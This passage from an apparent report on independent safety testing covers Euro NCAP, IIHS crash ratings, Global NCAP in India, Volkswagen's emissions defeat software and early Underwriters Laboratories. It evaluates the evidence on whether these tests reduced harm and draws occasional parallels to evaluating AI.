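The Volvo's results and Euro NCAP (1997)'s sheet for the Rover 100 show how much two cars could differ in crash protection while both were legal to sell. In the frontal crash, the windscreen pillar on the driver's side moved back 48 mm in the Volvo and 488 mm in the Rover. The steering wheel moved back 59 mm in the Volvo and 312 mm in the Rover, where the driver's door also split apart. The Volvo was bigger and newer, so this wasn't a fair comparison of the two companies' engineering, but it was still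 useful to anyone choosing a car.

Five months is far too short to design a car, so the S40's result reflected the selection of an existing design rather than improvement in response to the February results. It also disproved the argument that the standard was out of reach. Makers showed the first clear signs of changing their behaviour a little later. The Volvo S70 narrowly missed a fourth star in 1998. When the programme introduced a test in which the car slides sideways into a pole, Volvo paid for one to show that its head-protecting airbag worked, and Euro NCAP (1998) records that the car got its fourth star.

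According to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* (2017), Renault made safety a priority after a disappointing three-star result for the Laguna. Its next Mégane got four stars. In June 2001 the second-generation Laguna became the first car to get five stars, which the pole test had made possible. *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016), a history by people from the programme and its member organisations, reports that manufacturers increasingly made five stars the goal for every new model after that.

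By then carmakers were paying for tests of their own cars, and Renault was advertising its stars. At the programme's tenth anniversary the chief executive of Fiat, whose Punto had received two stars in 1997, said that European manufacturers were "proud to be associated with this initiative". The European Commission, which quotes him, says the same manufacturers were very hostile at first. Contemporary records support both the resistance in 1997 and the competition by 2001.

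When and why Rover discontinued the 100 is less clear than the anniversary accounts suggest. The AA states that Rover stopped selling the car less than six months after the test, as a direct result of it. Evo adds that sales collapsed, but gives no figures. Yet Honest John's *Rover 100 ends* (1997) dates the last car off the line to 23 December 1997, more than ten months after the results. Cars Forgotten Stories' *A British car to beat the world* (2020) reports, with some scepticism, the management's explanation that the model had reached the end of its natural life.

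Management had a point, though. The design was almost 17 years old, and Green wrote four days after the results that Rover kept selling it only because it couldn't afford a replacement. He hoped that the tests would "speed the death process a little", and they probably did. The law would have let Rover sell the car unchanged until 2003, so the publicity is the most likely reason it ended in 1997. But the car was already near the end of its life, so this case doesn't show that a test can make a company withdraw a healthy product.

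### Who chooses the cars and who pays

Each Euro NCAP member organisation, such as a government or a motoring club, now sponsors at least one test a year and usually picks a model that matters in its own country. Manufacturers often ask for tests of their own cars as well. Euro NCAP may buy a car anonymously from a dealer, collect it from the factory or pick one at random from production, and it applies the same tests whoever pays. Testing cost more than €160 million in the first twenty years and produced about 630 published ratings, at roughly €250,000 a rating, excluding the price of the cars.

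A carmaker paying for its own test raises the same concern as an AI developer hiring its own evaluator. The risk is limited because a carmaker gains little by not submitting a model. If it doesn't submit a popular model, a Euro NCAP member can choose that model for testing anyway. About 90% of new cars sold in Europe have a valid rating, so buyers rarely have to guess what a missing one means.

Carmakers have kept some influence over which version of a model the laboratory crashes. In *NCAP stars lose their sparkle*, Weaver investigated the Renault Modus, which in 2004 became the first car of its size to get five stars. The tested car had curtain airbags, but the cheapest version on sale did not. Six of the seven Renault dealers Weaver asked said the cheapest version was a five-star car too. Renault pointed out that this version made up only 1.2% of Modus sales. Hobbs, by then Euro NCAP's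 secretary general, accepted that manufacturers were advertising one version's result as if it covered the whole model, but was reluctant to force a change: "If we insisted on a change, we'd lose the publicity."

A programme with no legal power needs people to hear about its results, and much of Euro NCAP's publicity came from the companies it was testing. Euro NCAP has since dealt with most of the problem. It normally fits the test car only with safety equipment that is standard across the European Union, and since 2016 it has sometimes given a second rating to cars with an optional safety pack.

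### Moving the target

By 2007 many cars were getting five stars from Euro NCAP for protecting adults, as had already happened with the American ratings. Van Ratingen and colleagues noticed that the press was losing interest. The top scores also drew attention away from pedestrian protection, which had a separate rating and remained poor. So in 2009 Euro NCAP merged everything into one rating that covered adults, children, pedestrians and safety technology such as electronic stability control, which helps to stop a skid. A car that did badly in any one area could no longer get five stars.

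Euro NCAP has kept raising its requirements and now does so every three years. A rating expires after six years at most, because the requirements have risen since the car was tested. Euro NCAP warns buyers against comparing ratings from different years unless the changes to the requirements between them were minor. A car that meets the legal requirements but lacks important modern safety technology gets no stars.

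New requirements haven't spread the scores out for long, because makers learn to meet them. Ward reported in 2018 that 79% of cars sold in the European Union had five stars. The stars then help buyers little more than the American ones do, though makers have had to add something to their cars to get them.

Manufacturers can see from a published test procedure exactly what they need to improve and what they can ignore. In the frontal crash test, for example, the dummies always sit in the same position, so their knees hit the same small areas of the dashboard. Manufacturers removed hard objects from those areas but often left them everywhere else, particularly around the steering column. In real crashes, people hit their knees on almost any part of the dashboard they can reach. Euro NCAP responded by inspecting the whole dashboard and deducting points for hazards that the dummies' knees had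 not hit.

In *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*, Smy quotes Michiel van Ratingen, the programme's current secretary general, calling this kind of optimisation "the downside of Euro NCAP". For thirty years most tests used a single speed and a single angle or overlap. Under the 2026 rules for crash-avoidance systems, Euro NCAP instead announces a range of speeds and situations, and testers may try anything within it. Testers also drive on public roads to check whether cars read speed signs correctly, and from 2029 they will do the same for other driver-assistance systems. Van Ratingen wants to extend the idea to crash protection.

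Designing a car for a test should be much harder when nobody knows the test's exact form in advance. The results will probably be somewhat less comparable, though, since two cars may not face quite the same situations.

### Whether more stars meant fewer injuries

*How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) was the first large check on the ratings. It used Swedish police reports of two-car collisions from January 1994 to March 2000. Like Kahane, Lie and Tingvall compared the two drivers in each crash. For each group of cars, they divided the number of crashes that hurt the driver of a car in that group by the number that hurt the other driver. Four-star cars were in 59 crashes with a death or severe injury. Their own drivers were killed or severely injured in 31 of these and the other drivers in 48, a relative risk of 31 ÷ 48 = 0.65.

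| Stars | Crashes with a death or severe injury | Relative risk | Average weight | Relative risk after adjusting for weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 1,227 | 0.92 | 1,332 kg | 0.98 |
| Two | 226 | 0.92 | 1,260 kg | 0.89 |
| Three | 267 | 0.61 | 1,450 kg | 0.75 |
| Four | 59 | 0.65 | 1,362 kg | 0.70 |

Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or none, a figure safety campaigners have repeated ever since. Part of the gap came from weight, because a heavier car slows less abruptly in a collision. After adjusting for weight, at 7% of risk for every 100 kg, they found an advantage of 16% to 29%, depending on the groups compared. They found no difference in minor injuries.

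They warned that the result "should not be seen as proof" that the scores predict anything, particularly for individual models. A company that cares about safety will tend to build cars that do well both in the laboratory and on the road, but it doesn't follow that a car designed purely to score well would protect anyone. Lie also worked for the Swedish road administration, one of the programme's founders.

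In 2010 Lie and Tingvall, joined by Anders Kullgren of the Swedish insurer Folksam, repeated the study with police and insurance records and a wider range of ratings. The risk of any injury was 10% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars (±2.5 points), and the risk of fatal or serious injury was 23% lower (±8 points). The risk of death was 68% lower, though the margin was ±32 points. It makes sense that the reductions were larger for more severe injuries, because Euro NCAP designed its crash tests around the speeds at which people die.

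German data point the same way. Pastor's *Paired-Comparison Study* started from a police database with 235,047 records of cars of rated types, but only 495 of the collisions were head-on crashes between two rated cars that killed or severely injured someone. In 174 of them both drivers were equally badly hurt, which left 321 to compare. When the cars weighed the same, the driver of a four-star car had about a 70% chance of being less badly hurt than the driver of a one-star car. That advantage disappeared if the one-star car was roughly 30% heavier. The stars don't account for weight, so a buyer who compares a small five-star car with a large four-star one can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

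The British study *Real-world performance of vehicle crash test* (Segui-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton, 2010) examined 1,259 people in crashes between 1996 and 2008 that resembled the laboratory tests. It found no significant relation between Euro NCAP scores and death or severe injury. Drivers of cars with worse scores had slightly lower odds of severe head injury in frontal crashes, but the uncertainty ran from a fifth of the risk to about double. Because that range is so wide, the study can't rule out the effect the Swedes found. It does count against treating a one-grade difference on one body region as meaningful.

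The studies support using the stars to avoid unsafe cars, and the American evidence supported little more than that. The studies offer much less evidence on whether the programme caused makers to build safer cars.

### What the 78,000 lives rest on

Global NCAP claims in its anniversary release that Euro NCAP's tests "helped save more than 78,000 lives". According to an endnote, the figure is an estimate of car-occupant deaths prevented between 1998 and 2015, based on a report by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels research and campaign group.

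That report, ETSC's *Ranking EU Progress on Road Safety* (2016), counts prevented deaths by assuming that annual deaths would have stayed at their starting level and treating any reduction below that level as deaths prevented. For 2011 to 2015, this gives 20,580 fewer deaths than if the 2010 number had continued. The 78,000 looks like the same kind of sum over a longer period. If so, it includes the effects of everything that made car travel less deadly in those years, including speed cameras, better roads and even recessions. ETSC cites an OECD finding that the economic slowdown may account for two thirds of the fall in deaths between 2008 and 2010.

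ETSC's *Ranking EU Progress on Car Occupant Safety* (2014) reports that deaths among car occupants fell 55%, from 27,700 in 2001 to 12,345 in 2012. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and other road users fell 41%. If deaths among car occupants had also fallen 41%, about 16,300 of them would have died in 2012. So only about 4,000 of the 15,355 fewer deaths, roughly a quarter, are specific to people in cars. That quarter includes the effects of legal crash tests and seat-belt enforcement as well as the ratings. The estimate is crude, and it would understate the benefit if better cars also protected people outside them, but it gives a better idea of the scale than the 55% fall does.

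Ward himself credits the 78,000 to "the combination of EU legislation and Euro NCAP crash ratings", which is fairer than the press release.

The effects of the 1998 law and Euro NCAP's ratings are hard to separate because both used the same offset crash, at 56 km/h for the law and 64 km/h for the ratings, and they arrived twenty months apart. Carmakers would have had to strengthen their cabins to meet the law even without Euro NCAP. But the law doesn't explain why they went so far past it. According to the AA, a car that only just met the new rules would earn about one star. Within a few years most cars on sale were well above that, and Renault was aiming for five stars, which no law required.

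Ratings did little to improve pedestrian protection when there was neither a law requiring it nor demand from buyers. Euro NCAP tested pedestrian protection from the start and published the results alongside those for occupant protection. Yet a decade later, according to the European Commission, only one model had four stars for protecting pedestrians and under 7% had three. Van Ratingen and colleagues describe an industry "unwilling to make the necessary investments". Buyers gain nothing from a softer bonnet because it protects other people. Designs improved noticeably only after 2009, when pedestrian scores began to count towards the overall five-star rating and a new European regulation appeared. Again, it is impossible to say which of these changes caused the improvement.

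Buyers may have mattered less than people assumed, even where their own safety was at stake. In a Bloomberg interview, *The Global Struggle to Build Safer Cars* (2025), Ward, who sat on Euro NCAP's board in the 2000s, says the board looked into how much ratings affected buyers at the point of sale and found the influence "surprisingly low". Ward thinks the ratings instead influence decisions inside car companies. When engineers, accountants and marketing people argue over what a new model needs, somebody asks how many stars it will get, and if the answer is three, the accountants agree to spend more.

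This is one man's recollection, but it goes against his interest, because his organisation's public case relies heavily on informed consumers. It also fits the American record, where cars improved before there was much sign that buyers cared.

### The same crash in India

Global NCAP took the method to India in 2014. The country's most popular model, the Maruti Suzuki Alto, had no airbags and an unsafe structure, and it failed along with almost every other Indian car in the early tests. People told Global NCAP that Indian buyers were too careful with money to pay for airbags and that the tests were irrelevant to local conditions. The argument about buyers was the same as Ford's "safety doesn't sell", though it was more plausible in India.

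A more serious objection was that if safety equipment makes the cheapest car more expensive, some families will stay longer on a motorcycle, which is more dangerous than even a bad car. Ward answers that there is no real evidence of this. He argues that people in Delhi ride motorcycles because they are convenient in traffic, and would keep them after buying a car. That may be true of Delhi, but it doesn't show what happens when the price of a first car goes up.

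The failures made the front pages. That summer the minister for rural affairs died in a car crash in Delhi, and the following year the government announced it would raise its safety standards. By 2018 India was applying the offset frontal test that the European Parliament had voted for in 1996. Carmakers began competing seriously on stars only after that. Tata's Nexon got five stars from Global NCAP in December 2018, and the company built much of its advertising around such results. In 2025 Ward described another five-star Tata, the Punch, as India's bestselling car.

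Publicity seems to have done the most to start the process, but a government minister died in a road crash a few months after the first results, and nobody knows what the government would have done otherwise. Regulation did the most for buyers of the cheapest cars because it applied to every maker, even those whose customers didn't read about crash tests. The evidence for buyers' demand is the weakest of the three. Maruti remained India's best-selling carmaker through years of poor ratings. Tata evidently believed that safety would win customers, but its sales also depended on new models and prices, so its success doesn't prove that safety won them.

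Ward complained in 2018 that some international carmakers were selling new models in poorer countries that they knew would fail tests Europe had applied for twenty years. These companies already knew how to build a safer car, and some competed for stars in Europe, but they did not apply the higher standard where neither a law nor a published rating required it. After three decades of promoting ratings, Ward concludes that "if you want safe features throughout the whole car market, you've got to regulate". The European Commission's research summary *Safety Ratings* (2018) makes a similar point, that ratings contribute to large reductions in casualties when they work alongside legal standards that are in force or planned.

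India's government started its own programme, Bharat NCAP, in 2023. Maruti eventually accepted crash ratings. In November 2024 its Dzire became the first Maruti to get five stars from Global NCAP, and the company has since put several models through Bharat NCAP. But manufacturers normally choose which cars to submit to the Indian programme, so a company can leave out a weak model, which Maruti could not do with the Alto in 2014.

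## Crash tests run by American insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has published crash-test grades for new cars since 1995, alongside the federal star ratings from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A poor NHTSA rating could lead to a test of whether the model meets legal standards, but a poor IIHS grade leads only to bad publicity. If carmakers redesigned their cars to earn better IIHS grades, they are therefore less likely to have done so out of fear of the regulator. For this reason, IIHS testing is the best of the car cases for judging what a private tester can achieve.

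### Why insurers pay for crash tests

Three insurance associations founded the institute in 1959, and it became an independent research body about a decade later, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. More than 100 insurers now fund it in proportion to the premiums they collect. Together they collect 94% of American private car liability premiums, according to IIHS's *Membership*, so few insurers benefit without paying.

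Insurers pay out when cars injure people, so giving a dangerous car too high a grade can cost them money. They can check the grades against their own claims. A sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, gathers claims data from companies that collect about 85% of car insurance premiums and reports losses for each car model. Insurers backed UL in 1894 because they had a similar interest in preventing fires. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed having insurers verify AI.

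Insurers and the public want slightly different things from a test. IIHS (2025) explains that the institute rated head restraints from 1995 because neck sprains were the most frequently reported injury in American car insurance claims. The institute later tested systems that stop drivers reversing into things, which seldom injures anyone badly but leads to many claims. The difference has been small for cars, because the institute chose its main crash tests by looking at which crashes kill people.

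Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, wants a similar body for AI. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposes one with the institute's strengths: tests that it keeps revising, expert staff and financial independence. Frazier suggests several possible funders, including AI insurers and a trust that the largest AI labs would set up and maintain. He also wrote a case study of the institute's crash tests for a collection that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned to inform AI standards. In his essay in The Regulatory Review's *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, he credits the institute with turning safety measures "from a burden to a competitive advantage".

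Frazier concedes that car crashes are immediate and familiar, while some harms from AI may take years to develop. This difference is a particular problem for tests funded by insurers. Car insurers receive a steady supply of claims, which they can use to check whether their tests predict anything. An insurer covering rare or slow harms from AI would have far fewer claims to check against.

### The first test and the four grades

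The institute normally buys its test cars from dealers. Its first test, introduced in 1995, was a 40 mph offset crash on the driver's side, much like the one Euro NCAP adopted two years later. Engineers measure how far the structure has pushed into the cabin and review the readings from the dummy's sensors. They also put greasepaint on the dummy's head and knees to see what it struck, since a near miss for the dummy could injure a taller person.

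The institute grades the result as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2003 it added a side test, in which a 3,300-pound barrier roughly the height and shape of an SUV's front hits the car at 31 mph. In this test, a poor result for the cabin's structure adds 10 penalty points, and a poor reading from a dummy's head or neck adds 20. A car with a total of 6 points or fewer is rated good, and one with 34 or more is rated poor.

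Grades rose quickly. According to IIHS's published test descriptions, most cars earned poor or marginal grades when frontal testing began, and all now earn good grades in that original test. In the side test, 17% of vehicles earned good grades in 2003, more than half did in 2007, and every vehicle tested in 2010 did.

This is the same ceiling effect that weakened the federal stars, and the institute has responded by repeatedly adding and replacing tests. Since 2005 it has also given an award, Top Safety Pick. IIHS's *2012 Top Safety Picks* lists good grades in four tests as the requirement for that year, and later winners had to do well in more. In 2021 the institute introduced a side test with 82% more energy than the old one, and IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) reports that only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested earned a good grade. The institute dropped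 its roof-strength test in 2022 because nearly every vehicle was getting a good grade.

### Whether better grades meant fewer deaths

*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) compared drivers in fatal crashes between two vehicles. In head-on crashes, drivers of vehicles with a good frontal grade had about 74% lower odds of dying than drivers of vehicles with a poor grade (uncertainty range 28% to 91%). Across all types of crash between two similar vehicles, the difference was 34% and not statistically significant.

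The institute now gives a smaller figure for head-on crashes, a 46% lower risk of death. The gap may arise because the earlier figure compared odds, not risks. Reductions in odds look larger than reductions in risk when deaths are common, as they are in a sample of fatal crashes. If 70% of drivers of vehicles rated poor died in such a sample, 74% lower odds for drivers of better-rated vehicles would mean that about 38% of them died, a 46% lower risk.

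The evidence for the side grades is stronger. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund studied drivers whose cars were hit on the left between 2000 and 2009. Every model in the study had side airbags for the head and torso as standard, so the presence of airbags could not explain differences in death risk between grades. They recalculated each grade for the driver alone, then adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight.

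| Driver's side-test grade | Driver deaths | Deaths per 100,000 drivers in left-side crashes | Adjusted risk compared with poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 44 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 99 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 64 | 347 | – |

When Teoh and Lund put all the components of the grade into one model, only the structure's resistance to being pushed inwards predicted deaths. The dummy readings did not significantly improve the prediction.

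Vehicles with good side grades also had 57% fewer deaths per registered vehicle in frontal crashes than vehicles with poor grades, and 65% fewer in rear crashes. Teoh and Lund attribute this to stronger cabins, which is plausible for frontal crashes. Stronger sides seem less likely to prevent two thirds of the deaths in rear crashes, so differences in drivers, mileage or other equipment probably explain some of the gap. The 70% figure is more reliable because it compares drivers who had all been in side crashes, though the crashes may not have been equally severe.

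The institute has also estimated how many lives its grades have saved altogether. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, put the total at 48,352 between 1999 and 2024. They calculated each year's figure as follows:

lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

D is the number of deaths that year in the relevant kind of crash, and E is the fraction by which the death rate is lower in vehicles rated good than in the rest. G is the share of rated vehicles on the road with a good grade, and G₀ is that share when the test began. For belted people in side crashes, E is 0.47. If the share of vehicles rated good rose from 10% to 90% and 1,000 people died, the formula would give about 650 lives saved.

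The formula assumes that the institute caused the whole rise in good grades. Some cars would have improved anyway, because federal rules and ratings were changing too. Schumacher and colleagues tried to limit this problem by comparing only vehicles with certain airbags and, from the relevant model years, electronic stability control. But they did not adjust for the driver's age or the vehicle's weight. In the kind of crash covered by the original frontal test, they found that the death rate in vehicles rated good was 44% lower for people without seat belts but only 19% lower for people wearing them, although the test dummy wears one. Differences between the people in good and poor vehicles may account for part of this. The total is better founded than the 78,000 lives claimed for Euro NCAP, because it is based on a comparison of good vehicles with others, but it probably still overstates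 the effect of the grades.

### A quarter of the front

By 2009 the institute's researchers were looking for the crashes that still injured people in cars with good frontal crash grades. Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes* reports that only 6% of the people in the cases they studied had been in full-width crashes like the one in the federal test. Nearly a quarter of the serious frontal crashes involved just the corner of the car. In these crashes the obstacle misses most of the structure designed to crumple and can push the front wheel back into the driver's footwell.

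The institute introduced a test of this crash in 2012. The driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. Claims Journal (2012) lists the first results, for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. The Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good and the Infiniti G acceptable. Four cars were marginal and four were poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4. The BMW 3 series was rated marginal even though it was a Top Safety Pick that year. Its engineers had designed a car that did well in the existing tests, but much of its protection depended on where it was hit.

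Volvo appears to have gained some customers. Cicchino (2012), in *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*, found that S60 sales at the 158 dealers who gave figures rose 41% from the week before the results to the week after. The week before had been slow, though, and the rise was only 16% compared with the week before that. The S60's share of Volvo sales is more telling. It rose from about a third or less in the two weeks before the announcement to about 40% in the week of the announcement and the week after. Like the Subaru figures from a similar survey, these figures cover too short a period to show that the effect lasted.

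Carmakers responded to the test within a few years. When it began, only about 10% of vehicles earned a good grade, and 40% got a poor one. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those then earned a good grade. The manufacturers strengthened cabins, lengthened side airbags and sometimes extended the bumper or added parts to catch the barrier. They showed little sign of the hostility that met Euro NCAP in 1997. When the 2013 Toyota RAV4 got a poor grade, for example, Toyota said it was working on a better one.

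*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found a modest benefit on the road. Drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. Federal records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the comparison included all frontal crashes. If small-overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and accounted for the whole benefit, the risk of death in those crashes would be nearly 50% lower for drivers of vehicles rated good.

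### The versions and seats nobody tested

For 2015, Ford fitted the crew cab version of its F-150 pickup with bars that push the front wheels away from the cabin in a small-overlap crash. It left them off the extended cab, which has a smaller second row of seats. The crew cab got a good grade and a Top Safety Pick award. Gardner Web's *Ford F-150 Super Cab Scores Poorly in IIHS Safety Test* reports that the institute tested the extended cab only after the trade paper Automotive News had pointed out that it lacked the bars. The extended cab got a marginal grade, and the crash pushed its steering column back nearly eight inches.

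David Zuby, the institute's head of research, said the difference "shortchanges buyers" who expect both versions to protect them equally. Ford told Autoblog (2015) that it dealt with the crew cab first because it made up 83% of the truck's retail sales. Ford added the missing protection, and the extended cab won the award a year later, according to The Truth About Cars' *Ford F-150 SuperCab Earns 'Top Safety Pick' One Year After Crashgate* (2016). By then the institute was testing two body styles of each large pickup.

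A good grade on the driver's side did not guarantee one on the passenger's side. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) took seven small SUVs with good driver-side grades and crashed them on the passenger's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good grade. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The RAV4's structure came 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and its door opened.

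Six of the seven therefore got a worse grade on the passenger's side, but that count slightly overstates how many makers had strengthened only the driver's side. The Buick Encore's structure held up equally well on both sides, and it lost its good grade because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. The Honda CR-V's small difference could have been normal variation between tests. That leaves four models with much weaker protection on the passenger's side. A buyer couldn't have spotted most of them, because even with the bumper covers off, only two of the four looked different from one side to the other.

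Zuby said the institute had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that meant improving more vehicles quickly. This was sensible, since many cars carry only a driver. But it meant families could learn less about the passenger seat from a good grade than they probably assumed.

The institute began publishing passenger-side grades in 2017. Ten of 13 midsize cars earned good grades, one was acceptable and two were marginal (IIHS, *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings*, 2017). Some makers had evidently prepared, since the institute had said a year earlier that it might add the test. Small SUVs are a closer comparison with the 2016 group, and five of seven earned good grades on the passenger's side (FenderBender, 2018). By then, the institute required a good or acceptable passenger-side grade for its highest award, Top Safety Pick+.

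By 2023, virtually every vehicle tested was rated good on both sides, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). The institute now publishes one small-overlap grade, the lower of the driver-side and passenger-side grades. There is little evidence yet of how many lives the passenger-side test has saved. Schumacher and colleagues found that the death rate for belted people was only 3% lower in vehicles rated good, and estimated that 185 lives had been saved in total.

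### Which improvements carried over

In 2016 the institute also ran its older test, in which 40% of the car's front hits the barrier, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V. Both did well. Becky Mueller, who led the research, explained that carmakers sell many of these models around the world, and that countries where people drive on the left run this test on the other side of the car. Only the institute ran the small-overlap test, and until then only on the driver's side. The RAV4 protected both sides well in the older test, but only the driver's side in the small-overlap test. Two vehicles are a small sample, but the explanation also fits the other vehicles.

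Strengthening a car's whole cabin to earn a better grade protects people in several kinds of crash, which is probably part of why good grades in the side test were associated with fewer deaths in frontal crashes. Adding bars to one version of a truck, or thicker metal to one side of a car, is cheaper but protects people only in that version or on that side. Similarly, the frontal test used no dummy in the back seat for decades, and makers often improved belts and airbags only in the front. The institute added a small dummy behind the driver in 2022.

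This supports Frazier's emphasis on revising tests, but it also shows how much work revision takes. The institute needed a new or revised test for each gap, and it found the gaps partly by studying people who were hurt or killed in cars with good ratings.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Ford and Toyota made real improvements that covered only part of what buyers cared about. Volkswagen went further and made diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests, which a model had to pass by law before it could be sold, unlike a voluntary rating. In the laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the emissions controls fully on. In ordinary driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

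The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on American roads with portable equipment. In their 2014 results, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it on the road. California and federal regulators investigated, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using software that lowered emissions during official tests. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

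The engineers caught this by measuring ordinary cars in ordinary driving, which they could do without Volkswagen's permission. A stricter laboratory limit would not have caught it, because the software would still have detected the test. Since 2017 the European Union has required new models to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory.

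## Underwriters Laboratories from 1894

The engineers who caught Volkswagen didn't need its permission to test its cars, but Underwriters Laboratories (UL) depends on manufacturers to submit their products and pay for the tests. A manufacturer can therefore submit one product and sell another, which is the same problem Volkswagen's regulators faced.

### The fire insurers and the Chicago fair

The World's Columbian Exposition opened in Chicago in May 1893, with miles of new electrical wiring running through buildings made of plaster and jute. The year before, fire insurers had considered refusing to cover it. They were most worried about the Palace of Electricity, so they sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for the insurers' association in Boston. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, credits his inspections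 with at least part of the insurers' decision to cover the fair.

Merrill had already urged his Boston employers to set up a system for testing electrical equipment before it went on sale, but they turned him down. He found backers in Chicago. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, he started above a fire patrol station with two employees and $350 of equipment. His first report, dated 24 March 1894, covered an asbestos paper whose maker claimed that it was fireproof and didn't absorb water. Merrill found that it didn't burn but did absorb water, and was no use as an insulator. In 1895 his staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

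The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began paying for the work, and the laboratory took its present name in 1901. Its charter allowed it to test appliances and to contract with their manufacturers "respecting the recommendation thereof to insurance organizations". UL's results were therefore originally meant for insurers, and only later for shoppers.

### Whether manufacturers resisted

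UL's authorised history presents manufacturers mostly as allies. Equipment makers who had met Merrill at the fair asked him how to confirm that their products were safe, and some helped back the laboratory. Their contribution may have been small, because UL Standards & Engagement's *About Us* names only two insurers' associations as the original funders.

Merrill's first report on automatic sprinklers criticised several leading models. He and his colleague William Robinson checked it page by page at night, afraid that experts in the East would attack it. Merrill recalled that the makers he had criticised instead "came to pay their respects" and started making the improvements. In a 1914 speech, reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), he said that manufacturers in several industries had given his inspectors "hearty and unanimous" cooperation.

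Merrill was promoting his own laboratory. The authorised history also quotes a letter from C. F. Shallcross of the National Board, who wanted to keep the insurers out of "the wire controversy, the hose suit, and the Milburn Acetylene suit". These names suggest disputes with makers of wire, fire hose and acetylene equipment, but it isn't clear from the letter who sued or why.

*Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) gives a more independent account than the authorised history. The two are not fully separate, because Lytton relies heavily on *The Disaster Experts*, Scott Knowles's history of fire safety, and the authorised history reprints parts of that book. UL's executives toured the country to persuade manufacturers to label more products, and many evidently needed persuading. Some complained that UL set its standards too high in order to favour their rivals, and others accused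 it of monopoly. UL replied in 1922 that a monopoly "can be justified" as long as nobody else was equally competent, and it has since successfully defended itself against antitrust claims.

The recorded disputes were about particular products and UL's power over the market, unlike the European car industry's campaign against crash ratings in 1997. At least some makers wanted UL's tests from the start. Merrill gave one reason in 1914, arguing that without inspection, competition forced manufacturers to let quality slip. A company making sound wire would lose business to one making cheap wire if buyers couldn't tell the difference, so it gained from a test that its rival would fail. Gregory Allen's claim that firms wanted a tester to make their spending on safety visible fits these companies better than it fits the carmakers.

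UL has no grade above certification, so the part of the usual account in which makers go on to compete for better results doesn't apply to it.

### From application to label

A manufacturer first sent UL an application and a description of its device. UL then told the manufacturer how many samples to submit and in what sizes. If a machine was too big to move, inspectors went to the factory at the manufacturer's expense. A test could take from ten days to six months, and in 1916 the average was a month. Engineers exposed roofing to flames and an artificial gale, dropped heated safes, and crashed car bumpers.

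The engineers then sent their report to a council of outside experts with no commercial interest in the product. In 1914 this council had 22 members, including the director of the federal Bureau of Standards. By 1922 UL had separate councils for different fields, each with 8 to 48 members. If the council approved the product, UL sent a bulletin to the insurers and the full report to the manufacturer.

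About half of the products passed. Makers paid the same fee if their product failed, and UL refused to advise them on how to fix it. They could read the relevant standard, though, and a small change was often enough for the product to pass a second test.

UL sent insurers only the favourable results, so outsiders did not see the failures. This makes a pass weaker evidence of safety if makers can retake the test. In the example of safe and unsafe firms near the start of this report, an unsafe firm passed 30% of the time. If firms could make three independent attempts, an unsafe one would pass at least once 66% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability that a firm was safe from 50% to only 60%, instead of 75%.

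UL's tests probably suffered less from this because they were repeatable. Merrill said that a switch or fuse got identical results in Chicago and New York. If he was right, resubmitting a faulty switch unchanged would waste the fee, and the maker had to improve it to pass. Failures could then lead to safer products even if they were kept private.

Testing one sample gives little evidence about the units made later. "A laboratory test of a sample ware is, of itself, insufficient," Merrill said in 1914. UL re-examined approved products at least once a year, and its label service also inspected many products at the factory. A local inspector examined the first batch using a handbook of what to check at that factory, then returned regularly. For labelled fire hose, inspectors tested every section. By 1914 UL's inspectors were visiting about 1,000 factories, and 60% of its work took place away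 from its own plant. For some industries, UL also collected goods that customers had used for months or years, retested them and compared their defects.

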